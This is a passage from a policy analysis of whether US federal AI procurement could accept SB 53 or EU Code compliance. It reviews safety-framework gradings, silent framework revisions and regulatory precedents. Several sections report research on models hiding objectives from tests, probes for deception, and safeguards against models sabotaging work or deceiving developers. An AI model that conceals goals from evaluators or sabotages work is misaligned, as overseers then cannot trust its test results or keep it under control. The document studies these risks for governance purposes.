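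A score of 18% does not mean a company would fail SB 53 or the EU Code. The criteria are deliberately more demanding than current practice, and the team says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also describe frameworks from before SB 53 took effect, including a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The team discloses that SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

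The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a later grading in July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, though each expert graded only some of the subjects. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

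The two gradings agree on the top two companies but are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The institute's own panel still chose its grades. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Mistral's F matters for an acceptance clause because Mistral signed the EU Code. The panel's first recommendation to the company was to publish a full safety framework. Signatories must send their framework to the AI Office but need not publish all of it, so the office may have a better document than the public does. Still, if a federal clause accepted signatures, Mistral would satisfy it without anyone in the US government seeing that document.

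The panel's comments on individual companies are more useful to a buyer than the letter grades. The panel found that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI's gap is probably more serious for a contract clause based on SB 53. The law makes a company follow its own framework, but a framework that attaches no consequence to a threshold doesn't require the company to do anything when a model crosses it.

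### What a grade cannot show about conduct

Both gradings mostly measure what companies have written, so they could underrate a company with careful staff and a short framework, and overrate one that ignores a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

The SaferAI criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company earns credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' claims either, and it did not assess their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Weight security is one of the nine parts of the specimen federal condition, so the agency would have to ask the vendor about it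 directly.

An agency should therefore not use either set of grades as a pass mark. If it accepted only companies that scored above 30% with SaferAI, it would accept two companies and still know little about the models they were offering. The written justifications behind the scores are more useful, because a contracting office with no AI specialist could use them to find the promises a company has hedged and ask for firmer ones in the contract.

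### Whether outsiders could verify the promises

Some safety claims would be hard to check even if the company cooperated. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests that only observe a model's behaviour cannot prove that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Such tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability.

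Their paper, from May 2026, rates 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments by whether an outsider could verify compliance. For each one, they judge how much access to a model the evidence would require, on a five-level scale that starts with querying the model. They compare this with the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely get. Green means current access is enough, amber means special access arrangements could close the gap, and red means the necessary access is not available at scale. They rate SB 53 red and the EU Code amber. A red rating does not mean that a developer cannot comply with the law.

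Seth and Sankarapu's red code for SB 53 is hard to defend. They assume that developers must establish the absence of hidden objectives, but the statute requires developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk and summarize their assessments. The paper lists the same kinds of evidence for SB 53 as for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, yet codes Article 55 amber. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This mistake is worrying because SB 53 was one of only four entries they checked against the primary text.

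Their main argument holds despite these problems, and it should affect what an agency asks for. An agency can sensibly ask how a model performed on a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, or how often it refused certain requests, but the agency should not treat good results as proof that the model will stay under control.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, for example from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent verifiers usually don't have the access needed to run such a probe. They think this could be done on secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the fuller set of tests they propose isn't feasible for the largest models, which are the ones SB 53 was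 written for.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which a contract could use sooner. The levels describe how much confidence to place in an outside audit. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

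They also recommend that governments put audit requirements into procurement, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. Part 6 of the specimen condition only requires an outside organisation to check the vendor's testing. Specifying an audit level would make the requirement much clearer. An agency might ask for level 1 for the caseworker assistant and level 2 for a defence system, though few vendors could meet level 2 today.

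Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies frequently change their models and the software around them. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Without such limits, an agency that accepted a yearly audit might rely on a report about a model the vendor had already replaced. Many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from an audit requirement, but they call for a public-interest body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

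### How companies revise their frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. Zhu traced 710 commitments from the older version to the newer one. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision (a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy) would learn about it.

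Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 30% of these. For another 34%, the company named the kind of commitment that had changed but not how it had changed. For example, Google DeepMind's older text set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of research compared with 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 dropped the number and referred to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had sharpened its capability levels.

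Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure overstates the decline because it excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, just under half of all the changes were for the worse. Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

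The next table covers the revisions Zhu counted since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It leaves out Anthropic's updates after version 3.0, which the company published with every edit marked. "Not clearly announced" includes changes a company mentioned only in general terms.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
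| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Together, these revisions weakened or relocated 117 commitments and strengthened or added 166. Meta accounts for 70 of the 166. Every commitment counts equally in these totals, so adding a reporting detail carries the same weight as losing a promise to stop.

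SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of changes in the three accounted revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show any effect of the law, but Zhu has a plausible explanation for the lack of improvement. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog, but a company can meet either duty with a general statement. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

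A federal contract could require a redline, which is a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Companies can produce one easily. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left two of them unclear. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number or address, two of them with material changes. A version number therefore may not identify the text, which is another reason to attach a dated copy to the contract.

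These figures are less exact than they look. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to code the changes first and to check that coding, and no other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models agreed well with him on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. The figures also depend on how finely one divides a framework. The share that companies did not clearly announce falls to 49% when changes are counted by section instead of by commitment.

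### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known revision is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, although version 2.2 allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges.

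Anthropic explained this change publicly and at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. But Anthropic's explanation covered the main decision better than the details. Zhu counts 86 material changes, 27 of which the explanation did not mention at all. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

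SB 53 does not stop a company from dropping its most important safety promise. The law almost certainly allowed Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and may not have applied to it at all. Anthropic complies with the law through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the Responsible Scaling Policy is arguably not the document the law requires it to follow. Even if it were, Anthropic could have dropped the pledge as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

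Having two documents can also help a buyer. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the scaling policy into the compliance framework. He groups such moves with weakenings, but a commitment moved there may gain legal force, because SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework. An agency that compared only successive versions of the scaling policy would think the commitments had disappeared.

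Anthropic lists four versions of its compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and describes the changes, but it has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can no longer check the description against the texts. Neither SaferAI's published study nor Zhu's count of changes covers this framework, even though it is the document that a federal clause based on SB 53 would most likely accept.

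### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, before SB 53 applied. Zhu counts 30 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated, two that were strengthened and ten that were added. The old version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", which presumably mattered more to federal agencies than to most readers. The new version has only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog does not list this change.

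Zhu's collection, released in September 2026, has no third version of OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI has rewritten it since the Hugging Face attack, the change came too late to be included in his figures. SB 53 would let OpenAI make the framework stricter or looser, provided it published the new text and its reasons on time. OpenAI could also tighten its internal practice without changing the framework, but an agency would then have no published promise to rely on.

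xAI made 44 changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 (see table), and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of them. If that document was its framework under SB 53 and the changes were a material modification, xAI should have published a justification within 30 days. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have a separate compliance document, as Anthropic does. California's Attorney General or a contracting officer could settle the point by asking xAI for the justification.

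According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber capabilities above the thresholds in its draft framework, then removed those thresholds from the version it published in August. xAI may have had a good reason, but a buyer who had relied on the draft would have lost the protection of those thresholds just after a model exceeded them.

### The enforcement record

No penalty under SB 53 is known so far. California's suit against OpenAI may rest on other state law, so it does not yet show how a court would read a framework. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

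An allegation from February 2026 shows how hard that question can be. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public ruling on the allegation is known.

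Under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework and, at least at first, interprets it. If a federal agency accepted an ambiguous framework, a contracting officer would have to decide whether the developer had breached it. Attaching the framework to the contract might help a little, because courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The agency would do better to ask the vendor before award what any unclear promise means and put the answer in the contract.

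The European enforcement record is even more limited. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and no fine or public decision against a signatory of the Code is known. The Commission may have requested information from companies without announcing it. A US agency therefore cannot treat the lack of public cases as evidence that signatories are following the Code.

The public has learned nothing from incident reports yet, because both regimes keep them confidential. It is not known whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to Cal OES, or whether it had to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a September article in the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local headlined "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks". However, SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers might have made the attack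 reportable. Because it is unclear whether even such a prominent attack was reportable, an agency should define incidents in its own contract.

### When change makes the benchmark stronger

Someone who favors accepting compliance could reply that the companies' frameworks ought to change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. On this view, a federal clause that froze the 2026 texts would block improvements as well as weaker terms.

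Some evidence supports this reply. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and Meta's version 2 added 57 commitments. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking. The institute notes that several leading developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached. The laws may well have contributed to these changes, but public pressure and more capable models could also explain them.

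But the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge. A clause that accepts later versions only if they are at least as strict would keep the benefit. The agency would have to judge whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework, so it should ask for a copy with the changes marked.

### Changes made by the regulators

Companies have made nearly all the changes since January 2026. No amendment to SB 53 is known to have passed, and the EU Code's text has not changed since July 2025. This matters to an agency buying AI because a company's revision can change the promises behind a single contract overnight. A regulator's revision applies to every covered company and usually comes with public notice, which gives the agency more time to respond.

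Governor Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI, but California's main change so far concerns who checks the frameworks, not what they must contain. SB 813 provides for certifying verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors. These measures make the benchmark easier to verify, but only for developers that choose an outside check or have a customer who demands one.

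A federal agency could be that customer. It could require a report from an organisation that California has certified, so that its own staff would not have to judge the auditor. The value of the report would depend on the state's certification standards. A reasonable test would be whether they include the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend: auditors must disclose their financial relationships, companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and people must wait before moving between the companies and the auditors. Without these rules, the agency would have an official-looking report from an auditor that might still depend on the developer for its income.

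A state certificate would also not show how deep an audit went. An auditor could be fully independent and still see only what the company chose to show it. A federal clause would have to require both a certified organisation and a level of assurance.

The EU could improve verification without revising the Code. Zhu points out that the AI Office could calculate how many changes each company fails to disclose, because it already receives every version of a signatory's framework. If it published the results, a US agency could see which signatories had been open about their revisions without reading the frameworks itself. Under the AI Act, the office must also encourage reviews of the codes, particularly as technical standards emerge.

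Changes to SB 53's own text will probably come more slowly, because the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Politics may also limit how strict the updates are. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If legislators keep following industry practice, companies that weaken their frameworks now could lower the standard set by a later version of SB 53.

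## What happened when other regulators accepted each other's rules

Governments have relied on rules they did not write in other fields. California accepted federal emission standards for cars. The Defense Department tied its contracts to another agency's cybersecurity standard, and let contractors use cloud services "equivalent" to ones the government had approved. The EU accepted American companies' promises about personal data. All four arrangements had problems, which is partly why they are well documented. They are therefore useful as examples of how acceptance can fail, but not for estimating how often it does.

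### California and the federal car standards

The Clean Air Act lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the usual ban on state rules. In 2012 California and the federal government both had greenhouse-gas standards for model years 2017 to 2025, so carmakers would have had to prove much the same thing twice. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) let them meet the state standards by meeting the federal ones, an option known as "deemed to comply". By 2018 every manufacturer was using it, according to CARB's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2018).

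CARB judged the federal standards by whether they would cut emissions by as much as its own. Its resolutions allowed acceptance only if the final federal rule kept at least the reductions EPA had proposed in December 2011. CARB could calculate whether the rule did so because both sets of standards were limits in grams of carbon dioxide per mile. California's target for the smallest cars, for example, fell from 195 grams in model year 2017 to 131 in 2025.

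EPA decided whether each manufacturer had complied, but CARB kept its own access to the evidence. Under the California regulation, which Justia reproduces, a manufacturer had to choose the option in writing before the model year began. It then had to send CARB all the compliance data it gave EPA, along with EPA's decision, within 30 days of receiving that decision. It also had to report separate figures for California and for each state that had copied California's standards. The carmakers' trade association asked CARB to drop the state-by-state figures, which it called an unnecessary burden. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2012) explains that CARB refused because it needed the figures to verify compliance. The car rule was therefore stricter than SB 53's acceptance provision, under which Cal OES might never see an incident report filed under a federal rule.

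The trouble began when the federal government moved to weaken its standards. In January 2017 EPA confirmed its standards for model years 2022 to 2025. In March CARB kept the option, later citing that decision as its reason, though EPA had already announced that it would reconsider. In April 2018 EPA found that the standards might be too strict, and in August it and the federal highway-safety agency proposed freezing them at 2020 levels.

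CARB and the carmakers' associations disagreed about whether California would have to accept the frozen standards. California's regulation referred to the federal programme "as adopted" by EPA and "codified" in the Code of Federal Regulations. CARB thought this meant the existing standards. The associations thought it included later amendments, and one of them quoted EPA's 2011 understanding that California would accept federal compliance "even if amended after 2012". CARB replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) that it was not credible that it had agreed to accept federal standards however weak they became.

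CARB was probably right about what it intended, but it stated the condition in its resolutions instead of the regulation. A federal agency could easily make the same mistake by explaining in a memorandum why it accepts SB 53 compliance and then writing a contract clause that accepts it without conditions.

CARB proposed an amendment to fix the text on 7 August 2018, and it took effect on 12 December. The new wording, given in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2018), removes the option for model years 2021 to 2025 if a final federal rule published after 25 October 2016 alters the federal programme. Tesla had suggested ending acceptance only if CARB's executive officer found that the expected emission reductions would be lost. CARB's version requires no such finding, but read literally it would also end acceptance if EPA made its standards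 stricter. The specimen clause is closer to Tesla's suggestion because the agency withdraws a designation only when the other text no longer passes the equivalence test.

The amendment cost almost nothing because it kept the existing standards. CARB's estimates give some idea of the effects unconditional acceptance might have had. If standards had stayed at 2021 levels, cars would have emitted an extra 49 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from 2021 to 2030. Drivers would have spent $22.8 billion more on fuel, while buyers would have saved about $19.8 billion on new vehicles.

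Carmakers faced a harder return to California's programme than the matching targets suggested. They could not transfer federal credits to the state programme, so a company that had spent years complying with California's rules by meeting the federal ones would return with no credits. California also counted the emissions from generating an electric car's power, which the federal rules treated as zero. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) answered that any company wanting California credits could have chosen the state programme earlier. That is a fair legal answer, but the company would have had to give up the benefit of acceptance to protect itself in case acceptance ended.

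California could end acceptance without writing new standards because it had had its own since 2012, but it needed a waiver from EPA to enforce them. EPA withdrew the waiver in September 2019, and the final federal rule of April 2020 weakened the federal standards and triggered California's new wording. For more than two years, the state could not enforce the standards it had meant to fall back on. In the meantime, several carmakers signed separate agreements with CARB, partly to gain certainty for their planning, according to the National Law Review.

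EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, concluding that it should have judged the waiver only by the three criteria in the Clean Air Act (EPA, 2022). It had instead relied on a finding by the highway-safety agency that federal fuel-economy law preempted California's rules, and that agency had since repealed the finding.

By contrast, a federal agency that accepted SB 53 would not need California's permission to enforce its own contract terms. Congress could, however, remove the benchmark by preempting SB 53. The larger difference is that California could compare two numbers, whereas nobody can calculate whether one developer's framework reduces the risk of a catastrophe as much as another's.

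### A cybersecurity standard that was about to change

The Defense Department's clause on protecting sensitive information, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to secure their own networks according to NIST SP 800-171. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, writes and revises that standard, so the department had the same problem of relying on a text that someone else could change. The clause is not strictly deemed compliance, because it does not treat compliance with another regulator's law as compliance with the contract.

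According to Morrison Foerster's *A Sigh of Relief*, the clause required the version "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorized another. The required version could therefore change from one contract to the next but not during a contract, which is a sensible compromise on paper because it keeps each contractor's duties stable. Revision 2 was in effect from February 2020, so the wording made little practical difference for four years.

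In spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, and any company bidding on a defence contract after that would have had to meet it at once. Many contractors run one network for all their defence work, so they would have had to meet Revision 2 for old contracts and Revision 3 for new ones on the same machines. Revision 3 also left the adopting agency to set some values, such as how often to carry out a check. The Defense Department did not publish its values until April 2025, so for almost a year the clause would have required contractors to meet an incomplete standard.

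The Department of Defense issued a class deviation on 2 May 2024 that specifically required Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May, as Clark Hill's *DoD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* notes. The department said it wanted to give industry time for a more deliberate transition, and it also needed time to update its own supporting systems. Lockheed Martin welcomed the delay in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) and called the move to the new revision a significant undertaking for the industry.

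This repair took the least effort of the four. The deviation took effect immediately, and the title of *Not So Fast, NIST*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as the department retaking control over which requirements apply to its contracts. GSA could use the same tool to tie a reference to SB 53 or the EU Code to a specific version, but it would have to notice the coming change in time. NIST published a first draft of Revision 3 in May 2023, which gave the Defense Department a year of warning, but the department still acted only 12 days before the final version appeared.

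It is also easier to freeze a version than to move to a new one later. The deviation lasts until the department rescinds it, according to Mondaq's *US DoD Issues Class Deviation Delaying DFARS Implementation*, and the department set no date for moving to Revision 3. Later in 2024 the department named Revision 2 in the formal rule for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which checks contractors' compliance, so adopting Revision 3 across the board would now require another rulemaking. An agency that fixed the July 2025 version of the EU Code might get stuck in the same way, unless the clause required a decision on each new version. The 90 days suggested earlier would be enough to decide whether to keep the old text for now, but perhaps not to prepare for a new one.

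The department also had to change how it checked compliance. Contractors originally assessed themselves, and the government did not verify most of the results. CMMC, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, requires outside assessments for many contractors that handle sensitive information. Assessors can check Revision 2 item by item because it consists of 110 specific requirements, such as using multifactor authentication.

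The comparison with AI is weakest on whether new versions are likely to require more or less. The Defense Department kept its reference to an older version of the NIST standard because the new one would have required more work too soon. An agency relying on AI companies' own frameworks would mostly worry that the next version would require less. Citing a dated version helps with both problems, but in the AI case it would protect the government rather than the contractor. NIST also consults the public before it revises a standard, while SB 53 does not require developers to do so before revising their frameworks.

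### What counts as equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate

Another part of the same defence clause is closer to an acceptance clause. A contractor that stores sensitive defence information with an outside cloud provider must ensure that the provider meets security requirements "equivalent" to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, which has more than 300 security controls for systems whose failure could cause serious harm. The wording let contractors use providers that had never gone through FedRAMP's authorization process, which was slow and usually required a federal agency sponsor.

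The clause did not define "equivalent" or name anyone to decide which services qualified. A provider could call its own service equivalent, and the contractor, which might be a small machine shop, had to judge whether that was true. Some contractors no doubt asked for good evidence, but the clause gave providers with weak evidence little reason to admit it.

The department's chief information office tightened the test in a memorandum dated 21 December 2023. A provider without a FedRAMP authorization now had to show complete compliance with the latest Moderate baseline, confirmed by an assessment organization that FedRAMP recognized. The provider had to give the contractor evidence that included its security plan and the assessor's test plan and report. It also had to correct the deficiencies the assessor found, and a plan to correct them later was not enough.

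The memorandum left the contractor responsible for the choice of provider. The contractor had to review the evidence, approve the service for its own use, and make sure the provider could report incidents. The Defense Department's assessment centre could examine the same evidence. This is more demanding than accepting a certificate, because the contractor and the government can both see what the assessor tested.

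Cloud providers paid for much of the repair because they needed an outside assessment. Contractors had to read the results or move their data to an authorized service. No official figure for the total cost is known. The new test was stricter than FedRAMP in one respect. FedRAMP can authorize a service with known deficiencies if the provider has a plan to fix them, so a service could qualify for FedRAMP authorization but fail the test for equivalence.

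There is some logic to this. When an agency authorizes a service with known deficiencies, a government official has reviewed them and accepted the risk, whereas nobody in government does this for an "equivalent" service. But the difference in treatment could push contractors toward authorized providers even when another provider was just as safe. A framework condition could have the same effect if it accepted SB 53 documents largely as submitted but required a smaller developer to prove every part of its compliance through an outside audit. The smaller developer might then reasonably object that it could not realistically use the alternative.

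The case also reveals a gap in paragraph (c) of the specimen clause, which gives the vendor credit "to the extent that" the developer meets the accepted standard but does not specify who decides this. A vendor could simply declare that the developer complied, much as cloud providers once declared themselves equivalent. The clause should name the person who decides and the evidence the vendor must supply.

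An agency could not copy the 2023 memorandum directly for AI. FedRAMP already had a detailed baseline and a group of recognized assessors when the department wrote the memorandum. California does not have to start certifying AI verification organizations until 2028, and SB 53 has no list of controls that an assessor could check for complete compliance. An audit against the developer's own framework might find full compliance even if the framework required very little.

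### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

European law lets companies send personal data freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. The United States has no general federal privacy law like Europe's, so in July 2000 the Commission accepted a substitute called Safe Harbor. The Commission decided that companies gave adequate protection if they promised to follow seven privacy principles that the US Department of Commerce had issued on matters such as notice to customers and security.

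Joining Safe Harbor was much like signing the EU Code. A company certified to the Department of Commerce each year that it followed the principles, and the department put it on a public list. No official checked the claim first. If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against it for deceiving consumers, but it brought its first Safe Harbor case only in 2009, nine years after the scheme began.

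Safe Harbor fell because of US government surveillance. Edward Snowden revealed its scale in 2013, and Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. On 6 October 2015, in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's Safe Harbor decision. The court held that "adequate" protection meant protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

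The Commission had failed that test because it had never properly found that American law gave such protection, so the court did not need to decide whether the seven principles were adequate. The principles bound only the companies that signed up and gave way whenever US national security or law enforcement required it. Europeans also had no effective legal remedy against surveillance.

Two other parts of the judgment are more relevant to an acceptance clause. The court said self-certification was not unlawful in itself, but its reliability depended on effective ways to detect and punish violations. It also held that the Commission had to check periodically whether its finding was still justified. The Commission had identified serious problems with Safe Harbor in 2013 and was negotiating improvements, but it left the decision in force. An agency that accepted a signature in 2026 and did not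 review that decision until 2030 would be relying on self-certification in much the same way.

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. Companies still certified themselves, but the new framework added stronger monitoring by the Department of Commerce, a yearly joint review, written American assurances about surveillance, and an ombudsperson in the State Department to hear complaints from Europeans.

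The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems and Facebook. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the US authorities in court. The ombudsperson the negotiators had added to receive complaints did not solve this, because the office was not sufficiently independent of the executive and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence services.

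The court refused to allow a transition period, so the ruling took effect at once. The more than 5,000 companies that had joined Privacy Shield could switch to standard contract terms approved by the Commission, but they had to assess whether American law undermined those terms too. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under such terms after the judgment.

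A replacement was in place about nine months after the first judgment and three years after the second. The current one, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022, which limited surveillance and created a new review court. A later president could revoke the order. President Trump has already removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that the Commission cited when it approved the framework. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it then appealed.

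An American court reviewing a procurement clause would not apply the EU's standard of essential equivalence, and the agency would be concerned mainly with the model's safety rather than privacy rights. The judgments show that a promise can protect less than it appears to if a government can override it, not that the companies had broken their promises. SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts is such an override, and both SB 53 and the Code allow national-security redactions. A federal buyer should therefore read the exceptions in an accepted text as closely as the duties.

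### Comparing the four arrangements

| Case | Version accepted | Who judged compliance | What changed the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car standards | Disputed, then a fixed text | EPA, with the data also going to CARB | A state amendment, then a final federal rule that triggered it |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Current at each solicitation, then Revision 2 | Mostly contractors, later outside assessors for many | A class deviation |
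| FedRAMP equivalency | No version named, then the latest baseline | Nobody named, then recognized outside assessors | A department memorandum |
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | Principles attached to each Commission decision | Companies certified themselves; the FTC could sue | Two court judgments |

Referring to a fixed version of the rules helped in the car and NIST cases, but it did not protect Safe Harbor, whose seven principles hardly changed in 15 years while American surveillance expanded. A dated framework attached to a contract would likewise not show whether California's Attorney General had stopped enforcing SB 53 or the developer had dismissed the staff who carried out its tests. The yearly framework assessment that the EU Code requires might reveal the staff cuts, if the agency had a right to see it.

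The FedRAMP memorandum is the only one of the four repairs that used a dynamic reference, and it came a little over four months before the same department fixed its reference to NIST's standard at one version. The difference is defensible because FedRAMP is a federal programme with its own transition rules, and a cloud provider can spread the cost of a new baseline over many customers, which a small defence contractor cannot do. By the same reasoning, a federal clause could reasonably require a large developer to keep up with a new version of the EU Code while giving an integrator more time.

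Independent checking seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of version. In the car case, EPA tested or reviewed the vehicles and CARB received the data, so people argued about how strict the standard should be and hardly ever about whether carmakers met it. The Defense Department twice began by trusting companies' own accounts of their compliance and later added outside assessors. This history is a reason to include an assessment requirement in a framework condition from the start. Adding one later would affect vendors that had already priced their contracts without it.

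The cases also differ in what companies could do when acceptance ended. Carmakers could return to California's standards, and data exporters could use contract terms, though neither was easy. The specimen lets a vendor meet the federal condition directly, which is the right fallback, but it will work only if the agency can judge a direct submission. After five years of accepting SB 53 and Code documents, an agency might have no staff who had ever checked a framework against the nine parts. It could keep some of that ability by reviewing a few vendors directly each year while accepting SB 53 or Code documents from the rest.

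Politics disrupted the car and data arrangements far more than the two defence ones. The Defense Department controlled its own clause and relied on other parts of the same government, so it could act by memorandum or deviation. California and the Commission each relied on a government with different aims. A federal clause based on SB 53 or the Code would be more like the car and data arrangements, since neither California nor the EU writes its rules to suit federal buyers. The agency could still amend the clause quickly, but it would have no say in what California or the EU did.

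### Standards that companies write themselves

The government, not the companies, wrote the accepted standard in each of these cases. EPA set the emission limits, NIST and FedRAMP wrote the security requirements, and the Department of Commerce issued the privacy principles. Companies wrote their own privacy policies and security plans, but had to follow a common text. SB 53, by contrast, mostly lists subjects for developers to address and leaves the commitments to them.

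This makes CARB's repair harder to copy. One sentence with one date covered every carmaker because they all relied on the same federal programme. A similar sentence about SB 53 in a federal clause would guard against amendments by the California legislature, but not against the far more frequent changes that developers make to their own frameworks. The agency would need a separate date for each vendor's framework and someone to read each revision. If 20 vendors relied on the frameworks of six developers, GSA could manage this by doing the work once for each developer and sharing the result. If it were left to 20 contracting officers, some would probably miss a change.

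The EU Code fits the precedents better than SB 53 does, because its commitments are the same for every signatory and include some fixed duties, such as reporting deadlines. An agency could hold companies to one version of the Code, even if it is later revised, as the Defense Department did with NIST's standard. An assessor could check many of the Code's process requirements. But for the parts left to signatories, such as capability tiers, the agency itself would have to accept or reject the company's choice, preferably by writing the chosen threshold into the contract.

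## Whether the administration or Congress would agree

GSA could use a class deviation to issue an acceptance clause within weeks, but it would need the consent of an administration that has spent most of its term opposing state AI laws and European digital rules. Congress could also require acceptance by statute, but its members disagree about how far federal law should displace state law, and none is known to have proposed accepting state or European compliance.

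### Federal moves against state AI laws

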